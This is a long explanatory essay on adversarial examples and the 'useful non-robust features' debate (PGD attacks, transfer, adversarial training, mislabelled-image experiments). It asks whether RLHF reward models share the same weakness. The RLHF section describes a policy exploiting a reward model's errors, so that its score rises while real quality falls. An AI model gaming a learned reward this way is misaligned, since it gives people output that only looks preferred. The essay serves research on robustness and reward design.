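# Useful but non-robust features: what adversarial examples exploit, and whether reward models share the weakness

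## Adversarial examples and learned objectives

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed so slightly that people still interpret it the same way, but that causes a machine-learning model to give a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard example of a panda photograph, which a network labels correctly before mislabelling a second picture that looks identical to people. Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013 and still disagree about its cause. The disagreement matters beyond image recognition because developers now also train language models to write answers that receive high scores from another network, itself trained on human judgements. If the scoring network has similar weaknesses, ordinary training could lead the language model to exploit them, even without an attacker.

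### Classifiers and average error

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents an image as a row of numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset used throughout this literature, contains photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and ships. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A neural network turns those numbers into a label through layers of simple arithmetic. A large set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters θ, determines what the arithmetic computes.

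Training sets the parameters. Engineers choose a loss function L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network's output for input x fits the correct label y badly, and adjust θ in small steps that lower the average loss over a set of labelled examples. Their real aim is a low average over the whole data distribution D, the idealised source from which the examples come:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

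To check whether training has succeeded, researchers test the network on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. A network that does well on this test set generalises in distribution. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 that labelled 95.25% of the test images correctly.

Such a figure is evidence about typical inputs from that source. It provides very little evidence about rare inputs, and none about inputs that the source would never produce. The loss also doesn't depend on how the network reaches its label, so the network can learn any pattern that lowers the average loss, whether or not a person could see it.

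### Small changes and large errors

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and used an optimiser to find the smallest change that would make the network assign that label. This worked on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled various photographs "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see. Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while targeted changes roughly a sixteenth that size left none.

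Researchers usually define "slightly" by setting a limit, ε (epsilon), on the size of the change. They measure size in two main ways. The L∞ ("L-infinity") size is the largest change to any single number in the image. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. The L2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For CIFAR-10, with values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Ilyas and colleagues used an L2 limit of 0.5. That limit allows a change of about 0.009 (a little over two steps in 255) to every one of an image's 3,072 numbers, or a change of half the full range to just one of them.

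Both measures only roughly approximate what people notice. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that L∞ assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel and a change of equal strength across the entire picture.

Within the limit, an attacker looks for the change that does most damage. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied at length. It repeats three steps:

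1. Hold the network's parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose a little.
2. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss. In the L∞ version every number moves by the same amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
3. If the image has left the allowed region around the original, move it back to the nearest allowed point. This is the projection.

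In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, since the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that an attack using gradients alone would seldom do much better. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to PGD. The classifier with 95.25% accuracy fell to 4.49% at an L2 limit of 0.25, and to zero at 0.5.

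### Transfer and adversarial training

An attack of this kind uses one network's gradients, but the adversarial examples it produces can also fool other, separately trained networks. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a separately trained network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of them, though larger random noise caused it no errors. In the opposite direction the rate was only 6.6%, so the strength of the effect varies. Transfer also occurred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Attackers who cannot inspect their target can therefore compute a change on a substitute network, which *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls a "surrogate". Transfer is also a strong clue to the cause of adversarial examples, because the two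 networks must to some extent share whatever the change acts on.

The main defence is adversarial training, which replaces the average loss with an average of worst cases:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here S is the set of allowed changes. In practice, each training step uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum by altering the current batch of images, then updates the network on the altered images with their original labels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used an early version of this training with a single gradient step, which cut a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Ilyas and colleagues used the stronger PGD version to train a CIFAR-10 classifier that kept 70.90% accuracy under attacks at the L2 limit of 0.5, where the ordinary classifier's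 accuracy fell to zero. On unaltered images, the PGD-trained classifier was less accurate than the ordinary one, with 90.83% correct compared with 95.25%.

### Why such examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability that are close to nearly every image but that random sampling almost never hits. This describes where adversarial examples are but doesn't explain why training would produce such pockets.

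A later explanation was overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training sample. Tanay and Griffin showed that the boundary between two classes can tilt along directions in which the data hardly vary, until it lies very close to the data, with no loss of accuracy. In their linear classifiers, stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) reduced the problem. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is evidence against overfitting as a general explanation, because networks trained on different samples should fit different accidents.

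Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and a limit of 8/255, the increase is about 96 times the average weight, even though each change is too small to notice. The arithmetic is right, but Tanay and Griffin replied that the unit's normal output also grows with n, so the relative effect does not change. When they enlarged digit images from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, their linear classifier became no easier to fool. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the premise directly and found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction.

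The other candidate explanation was high dimension. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet a PGD search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a typical point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They proved that, for this dataset, any model that misclassifies even a small fixed fraction of the sphere must have errors near most points, wherever those errors lie, and that the distance to them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the dimension. It is unclear how closely natural images resemble spheres. Ilyas and colleagues object that geometry alone cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because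 adversarial training yields fairly robust image classifiers.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that adversarial examples can arise even when nothing has gone wrong in training. Images contain patterns that correlate with the correct label, on fresh data as much as on the training set, but that a tiny change can remove or reverse. The paper calls these non-robust features. A network trained for average accuracy uses any pattern that helps predict the label, so it relies on non-robust features as well as on features such as a cat's ears. An adversarial change flips the non-robust features and leaves the ears alone. The same change often fools other networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar features. Among other evidence, the paper reports that classifiers trained on adversarial images whose labels look wrong to people still learned to label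 ordinary images. It allows that some adversarial examples have other causes and exploit no such feature.

### Scores that another system maximises

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of adjusting language models to people's preferences, the output of one trained model becomes the target for training another. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic recipe. Developers first train a language model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a human judgement of which is better, and use the pairs to train a reward model: typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. If people chose response y_c and rejected y_r, the reward model's probability for that choice is

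$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. When the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss 0.69. When the preferred response leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13. Only the difference counts; adding a constant to every score changes nothing. In form, then, a reward model is close kin to a classifier. It learns from labelled examples to pick the preferred response, and developers can measure its accuracy on fresh pairs in the same way.

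The next stage has no counterpart in ordinary classification. The language model is treated as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation, and its actions are its responses. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that set the pattern for this kind of training, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score responses that are less and less like the ones people compared to produce its training data.

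*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard warning that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The usual precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point π_ref:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The second term is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty. It takes the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the policy's own responses. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or about 2.3, multiplied by β. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty keeps the policy near the reward model's training data and so prevents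 extreme overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

A KL penalty does not correct the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a policy confined to a smaller region still maximises the same imperfect reward there. Some recent large training runs have no KL penalty, but one of the two that the paper cites used rule-based rewards, so it had no learned reward model to exploit. Lambert describes how leading language models are now trained on checkable results, such as answers to mathematics problems, as well as with RLHF, but preferences that no rule can check still require a learned reward.

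A value network, a related kind of model, estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. In a game-playing program, the state is a board position, the value is roughly the chance of winning, and the program searches for moves that lead to positions with high values. Some forms of RLHF also use a value network's estimate as a baseline, and training makes choices more likely if they turned out better than the network predicted.

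Reward models, and value networks that guide a search, are learned objectives, meaning trained models whose scores another system maximises. PGD alters an image to raise a classifier's loss, and reinforcement learning alters a policy to raise a reward model's score, so both optimise against a function that training fitted to average cases. But PGD must stay within ε of a real image, while a policy can write any text whose reward outweighs the KL penalty, including text that any reader would recognise as bad. Do adversarial examples exploit real but fragile patterns in the data, or accidents of a particular network? And does the same answer hold for learned objectives?

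## What a useful non-robust feature is

Whether adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data depends on what counts as a pattern. Ilyas and colleagues define a pattern without reference to what people notice. They state the definition for problems with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1, but it extends to more classes.

### Usefulness and robust usefulness

A feature, in this sense, is any function f from an input to a number. It might measure how furry an animal looks, or it might add up a thousand pixels with weights that mean nothing to anyone. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature so that its mean over the data distribution D is 0 and its variance is 1, since otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as good. The feature's usefulness is then its correlation with the label:

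$$\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]$$

This number lies between −1 and 1. A feature is useful if its usefulness is positive, and reversing the sign of a feature with negative usefulness makes it useful.

Now suppose an adversary knows the label and may add to each input x any change δ from an allowed set Δ(x), such as all changes of size at most ε. The feature's robust usefulness is the correlation that survives when the adversary picks the worst change for every input separately:

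$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right]$$

Inf (infimum) is the lowest value that the adversary can reach or approach. If the result is still above zero, the feature is robust. A useful non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but robust usefulness below zero. It points to the correct label on ordinary data but, on average, to the wrong one under attack. The same feature can be robust for one ε and non-robust for a larger one.

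Other researchers have varied the definition. A correlation is an average, so a few extreme values can dominate it. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, therefore use accuracy. They treat the sign of f(x) as a prediction, and call a feature useful and non-robust if it beats guessing on ordinary data but an attack drives its accuracy to zero or close to it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) discusses a version in which a feature is non-robust if the adversary can make its distributions in the two classes nearly identical. A feature can be non-robust under that version but robust under one based on averages, or the reverse.

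### Why average error does not separate the two kinds

In this framework a classifier adds up its features with weights w_f and a constant b, and predicts the sign of the total. For a deep network, the features are the outputs of the last layer but one. The simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[y\left(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\right)\right] = -b\,\mathbb{E}[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\rho(f)$$

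This loss depends on each feature only through its usefulness, not its robustness. Practical losses are more complicated, but they don't measure robustness either, because an average over D evaluates features only at inputs that D produces, never at x + δ. Two features that take the same values on the data are therefore interchangeable in the loss, even if they behave very differently a tiny distance away. Adversarial training can distinguish them because it evaluates features at x + δ.

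The loss does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, but the training process may favour one kind. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove that standard training of a two-layer network mainly learns the non-robust features when the robust ones are sparse and the non-robust ones dense (roughly, a few strong cues against many weak ones). Tsilivis and Kempe found that very wide networks tend to fit robust features first and non-robust ones later. Both results hold in idealised settings, and neither settles which kind an ordinary network is more likely to learn.

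### A worked example

Suppose an object has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two measurements with independent noise. The first, x₁, follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1. The second, x₂, follows a normal distribution with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. The class means are only 0.2 apart in x₂, compared with 2 in x₁, but x₂ is so much less noisy that it predicts the label better. The most accurate classifier uses both measurements and predicts the sign of x₁ + 40x₂. Each weight is the measurement's mean when y = +1 divided by its variance, which gives 1 for x₁ and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for x₂.

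If an adversary can shift each coordinate by up to 0.2, the most damaging change to an object with label +1 is to lower both by 0.2. The mean of x₁ falls from 1 to 0.8, which matters little. The mean of x₂ falls from 0.1 to −0.1, which is its mean for unaltered objects of the other class.

| Prediction from the sign of | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
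| x₁ | 84.1% | 78.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| x₂ | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| x₁ + 40x₂ | 98.7% | 7.6% | 0.91 | −0.58 |

By the definition, x₁ is robust, while x₂ is useful and non-robust. The best combination, x₁ + 40x₂, is also useful and non-robust. More data would not help, because this is already the best possible rule for the distribution. A person who could not see differences as small as 0.2 would know only x₁ and would be puzzled by the classifier's failures. The best linear classifier against this adversary gives x₂ no weight, so robustness lowers ordinary accuracy by more than 14 points. If the adversary's limit were 0.05 instead of 0.2, x₂ would count as robust and would still be right 84.1% of the time under attack.

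A fragile feature can be an average of many weak measurements. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a model, later built on by Ilyas and colleagues, in which the label y is +1 or −1. One robust coordinate matches the label 95% of the time, and d others each have mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of these others alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can shift each by 0.06 can reverse the sign of all their means. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on this distribution has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack, even with unlimited training data.

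The definition does not require this conflict between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training produces an accurate classifier that is not robust.

### Two measures of distance

In the worked example a shift of 0.2 is small for x₁ and enormous for x₂. Ilyas and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. In their model the label is again +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input follows a multivariate normal distribution:

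$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\,\Sigma_*)$$

Here μ_* is the mean of the positive class, and the covariance matrix Σ_* describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The learner looks for the μ and Σ that make the data most probable, and with enough data it finds the true ones. It then classifies x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which is x₁ + 40x₂ for the two measurements above.

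Dividing by the covariance measures distance in standard deviations of the data. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a shift δ is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). A shift of 0.2 in x₁ has a Mahalanobis length of 0.2, while the same shift in x₂ has a length of 4. Both shifts count equally against an adversary's L2 limit.

The theorem gives the adversary a penalty of weight C on the size of its shift, and asks how much it can then raise the learner's loss, which measures how improbable an input looks for its own class. Up to a constant factor, the increase is

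$$\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I+(C\,\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\right)^2\right]-d \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^2-d$$

where d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix, tr adds up the diagonal entries, and σ₁, …, σ_d are the variances along the principal directions of the data. C must be large enough that every Cσᵢ exceeds 1. A direction with a very small variance brings Cσᵢ close to 1, and its term becomes huge. For a fixed total variance the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, which is to say when the Mahalanobis distance is proportional to ordinary distance. With the variances of the worked example (1 and 0.0025) and C = 500, the increase is 24.0. If the two coordinates shared the same total variance equally, it would be 0.016. Vulnerability in this model therefore comes from a mismatch between distance as the data measure it and distance as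 the adversary measures it.

The theorem is a little weaker than that summary, because its formula does not include the class means. A narrow direction adds to the loss even if it carries no information about the label, though a classifier may well ignore such a direction. The mismatch can cause wrong labels only if the narrow direction also helps to separate the classes, as x₂ does.

A companion result describes adversarial training in the same model. The learned mean stays correct, but the learned covariance becomes

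$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}$$

where 1/λ grows with the strength of the adversary. The effect is to blend the data's measure of distance with the adversary's. In the worked example, setting 1/λ to 0.05 corresponds to shifts with a typical L2 size of about 0.2. The learner then treats the variance of x₂ as 0.0625, 25 times its true value, and the weight on x₂ relative to x₁ drops from 40 to about 1.8. The resulting classifier is right 87.9% of the time on ordinary data, and 73.3% of the time when the adversary shifts each coordinate by 0.2. It has not lost the information in x₂. It behaves as if that information were much noisier than it is.

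### Overfitting, spurious correlations and shortcuts

Machine learning already had several names for patterns that a model should not rely on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) sorts them by where they stop working. An overfitting feature stops working on new examples from the same source, so it is not useful in the sense above, which averages over the whole distribution. A model that exploits x₂, by contrast, gains accuracy on data it has never seen.

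A spurious correlation holds on new data from the same source. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) defines it as an association without a causal relation, and gives the example of birds and their backgrounds. A classifier that learns to recognise waterbirds by the water fails on an unedited photograph of one in a wood, because the relation between background and label has changed. A non-robust feature instead fails because someone has edited the input, while the distribution of unedited inputs has not changed.

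A feature can be spurious or non-robust without being both. The water behind the bird is spurious but robust, because no imperceptible change to the image can remove it. x₂ would be non-robust but not spurious if it were a precise laboratory reading that a disease directly causes. The reading would be reliable in every hospital but still easy to reverse by tampering.

Experiments support the distinction between non-robust and spurious features. Adversarial training, the standard remedy for non-robust features, can make a model rely more on spurious ones such as the background of an image. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) evaluated twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did. They explain the effect using linear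 regression. An adversary with a fixed L2 budget does the most damage to a model that uses only the object's features. If the model also uses background features, the adversary has to divide the budget between the two. Under an L∞ limit, where the adversary can change every coordinate by the full amount, the effect appears only if the background features have a larger scale than the object's.

Features that are fragile to an adversary may still, in practice, be fragile to a change of data source. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* that the definition of a non-robust feature does not imply this. But on most of the medical datasets they tested, models that used non-robust features also performed worse under blur, noise and similar corruptions.

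"Shortcut" is the loosest of these terms, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition. Geirhos and colleagues use it for any rule that works on fresh data from the same source but fails under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture, because stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the training images. Many non-robust features are shortcuts by this definition, and Geirhos and colleagues say that adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning. But some shortcuts are robust, such as position in the picture, which survives any small change to the pixels. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses a narrower definition, in which a shortcut is easier to extract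 from the input than the intended feature but less predictive. x₂ is not a shortcut in this sense, because it is the more predictive of the two measurements.

### Examples in real photographs

The definition would be of little interest if only invented distributions had such features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for them in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs, using linear features: weighted sums aᵀx of the pixel values, rescaled as the definition requires. For these the effect of an attack is easy to compute, because a change δ adds aᵀδ to the sum whatever the original image was. Robust usefulness therefore splits into two terms:

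$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the ordinary usefulness. In the second, ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of aᵀx over the data, and ‖a‖_* is the furthest a change of size 1 can move aᵀx. For an L2 limit, ‖a‖_* is the length of a, and for an L∞ limit it is the sum of the absolute weights. A linear feature is fragile if an adversary can easily move it further than it normally varies. For x₂ in the worked example, the second term is exactly twice the first.

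Goh began with the singular vectors of the data, a standard set of patterns ordered by how much the photographs vary along them. The coarse patterns were robust and often useful. The fine-grained ones were less robust but also less useful, and no single pattern was both clearly useful and non-robust. Goh then added together all the patterns below a certain level of robustness, giving each the sign that made it agree with the label. The sum was both useful and non-robust. Many weak cues had combined into a strong one in real images, through the same mechanism that Tsipras and colleagues described.

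The pooled feature shows that the photographs contain this kind of information, but not that a trained network uses it. Tsilivis and Kempe came closer to showing that networks do use it. They worked with the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how similarly a network's outputs on two inputs respond to changes in its parameters. For a very wide network trained in small steps, this kernel stays fixed, and the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each of the kernel's eigenvectors. Each function fits the definition of a feature. They computed these features for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and aeroplanes, then measured each feature's accuracy on other images, with and without an attack. Many of the first 100 features were useful but not robust, and these looked like random noise to people. The leading features were fairly consistent across network designs.

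In the same study, Tsilivis and Kempe found that a simple remedy, keeping only the robust features of an ordinary model, did not produce a classifier that was both robust and reasonably accurate.

### Is the definition too broad?

A second construction in Goh's essay exposes a flaw in the definition. It combines a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that is unrelated to the label. In the worked example, we can replace x₂ with a measurement x₃ that has the same standard deviation of 0.05 but a mean of 0 in both classes. The sum x₁ + 40x₃ is right 67.3% of the time, and only x₁ contributes to that accuracy. When the adversary shifts each coordinate by 0.2, accuracy falls to 0.06% because of x₃. The sum meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature even though no part of it is both useful and fragile, because the model has added noise to a sound cue in the data.

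This kind of contamination is plausible. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that, for a certain family of data, ordinary training of a two-layer network adds to each neuron a small "dense mixture" that does little harm on ordinary data but makes the network vulnerable to adversarial examples. In that setting, most of each learned feature is already robust, and adversarial training only has to remove the mixture.

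In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that their definition allows contaminated features, but argue that their experiments exclude them. In one version of their experiment with wrong-looking labels, the original class of each adversarial image determined its new label. If the attacked classifier's features were contaminated, the attack would flip only their useless part. The useful part would still indicate the original class, but would now be paired with the wrong label. A new network trained on these images would learn that false association and fail on ordinary photographs, but this did not happen. The result is good evidence that contamination is not the complete explanation. They also concede Goh's point, because their evidence comes from the experiment, and the definition does not exactly describe what the experiment found. Goh regards finding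 a definition that excludes contaminated features as an open problem.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous. For every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so every distribution has non-robust features, and we learn nothing about a particular distribution by finding that it has them. For example, let f measure furriness, and let f′ equal f if every colour value is a whole number, as in any stored photograph, and −f otherwise. The two are identical on real images, but an adversary can reverse the sign of f′ by raising one colour value by half a step, so f′ is useful and non-robust.

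Nakkiran is logically right, because the data do not determine how a function behaves at points near the data. Average error cannot separate robust from non-robust features for the same reason. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) restricts the term to "data features", which must correlate with the data distribution, but f′ also passes that test.

The reply to Goh helps here too, but only in part. No ordinary network would learn f′ from examples. If someone altered photographs by half a step and relabelled them, a new network trained on them would learn to give furry animals the wrong label. The networks in the experiment instead learned something that carried over to unaltered photographs, so the alterations must have acted on features that separately trained networks also learn. This excludes artificial twins, but it makes what counts as a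 non-robust feature depend on which functions a given kind of network tends to learn, as well as on the data. That dependence on the family of classifiers was half of Nakkiran's complaint. Engstrom and colleagues allow for it when they say that some of these features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

Later work has mostly accepted the dependence and tried to make it precise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) treats a feature as a property of a classifier, distinct from the information in the input that it measures. Tsilivis and Kempe derive the list of features from the kernel, which is determined by the network's design and the training data. This rules out arbitrary twins. Crawford and colleagues use a practical test. They train four more copies of a network from different random starting points, and count a perturbation as altering a feature of the data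 to the extent that it also changes the copies' average output.

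## Classifiers trained on mislabelled adversarial images

The main evidence for non-robust features comes from experiments that change the training data but not the training method. If fragile patterns in photographs make ordinary networks fragile, a training set without those patterns should produce less fragile networks. A training set in which only those patterns agree with the labels should still produce networks that can classify normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues built three altered training sets to test both predictions. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs and groups about 200 ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, birds and insects.

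### Images rebuilt from a robust network

The robustified set is supposed to contain only robust features. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. The network's features for an image x are the outputs g(x) of its last layer but one. For each training photograph x, they picked a second training photograph at random and altered it, over 1,000 steps of gradient descent, until the network's features for it were close to those for x:

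$$\min_{x_r}\;\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

The resulting image, x_r, received the label of x. The method assumes that the descent leaves patterns the robust network ignores roughly as they were in the starting photograph. That photograph was chosen at random, so its class has nothing to do with the label of x, and those patterns should be useless for predicting the label.

They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it against adversarial attacks on normal CIFAR-10 photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

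| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Under attack, L2 limit 0.25 | Under attack, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced some robustness with the robustified set but almost none with the control set. The control images mostly look like their starting photographs, so their labels seem wrong to a person, yet the network trained on them still classified 87.68% of normal photographs correctly. The results were the same when the new network's design differed from the filter's, so the images did not just encode one network's parameters. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the robust accuracy by no more than two points.

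A network given standard training on the robustified set came out partly robust. Engstrom and colleagues offer this as a counterexample to what many researchers suspected, that some ingredient of standard training, such as the optimiser or the network design, makes networks fragile on any data. A peer reviewer of Ilyas and colleagues asked whether some training methods might still be more likely than others to produce non-robust features. The reply to the critics allows for this, since it denies any claim that the dataset is the only cause.

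This is the weaker half of the evidence. If the filter had removed every fragile feature, the new network should have been about as robust as the adversarially trained one, but it was much less robust. Part of the gap is ordinary failure to generalise, and part comes from the difference between rebuilt and normal images. At the limit of 0.25, robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt training images, 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on normal test images. The result also still depends partly on adversarial training, because an adversarially trained network was used to rebuild every image. Ilyas and colleagues compare the procedure to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Another reviewer noticed that the rebuilt images looked like unusually typical members of their classes and asked whether they were also less varied than the originals, which would be a second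 difference between the two sets. Later tests also failed to confirm that the new network was robust.

### Images labelled with the attack's target

In the other two sets, by contrast, only the fragile features agree with the label. Ilyas and colleagues took an ordinary network and chose a target class t for each training photograph. They altered the photograph with 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign it to t, keeping the change within an L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. They then labelled the altered photograph t and trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled photographs.

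In the random-target set, t is a random draw from all the classes. A person sees normal photographs with meaningless labels, such as a frog labelled "ship" or a truck labelled "cat". About one label in ten is right by chance, so the visible content of an image provides no information about its label.

In the shifted-target set, t is always the next class in a fixed order. In CIFAR-10's usual order, every aeroplane is labelled "car" and every cat is labelled "deer". To a person the labels are consistently wrong, so the visible content predicts them perfectly. A network that learned that relationship would misclassify every normal photograph.

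The new networks had the following accuracy on normal test photographs with their correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because 118 of the original classes are dog breeds, so a network that always answered "dog" might be right more than half the time. But a network would not learn to do this from either altered set, because the random targets are spread evenly over the nine classes, and the dog photographs in the shifted-target set are all labelled as another animal.

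Engstrom and colleagues explain the inference by comparing two possible worlds, only the second of which fits the accuracies in the table. In the first world, networks are sensitive to quirks unrelated to the classes. If the original network puts a large weight on such a quirk, an attack towards "deer" will set the quirk to its "deer" value, and a new network trained on the attacked images will learn to use it. The quirk is uninformative on normal photographs, so the new network should do no better than chance on them. In the second world, the attack changes patterns that really do distinguish deer from other animals, so a network that learns those patterns can recognise real deer.

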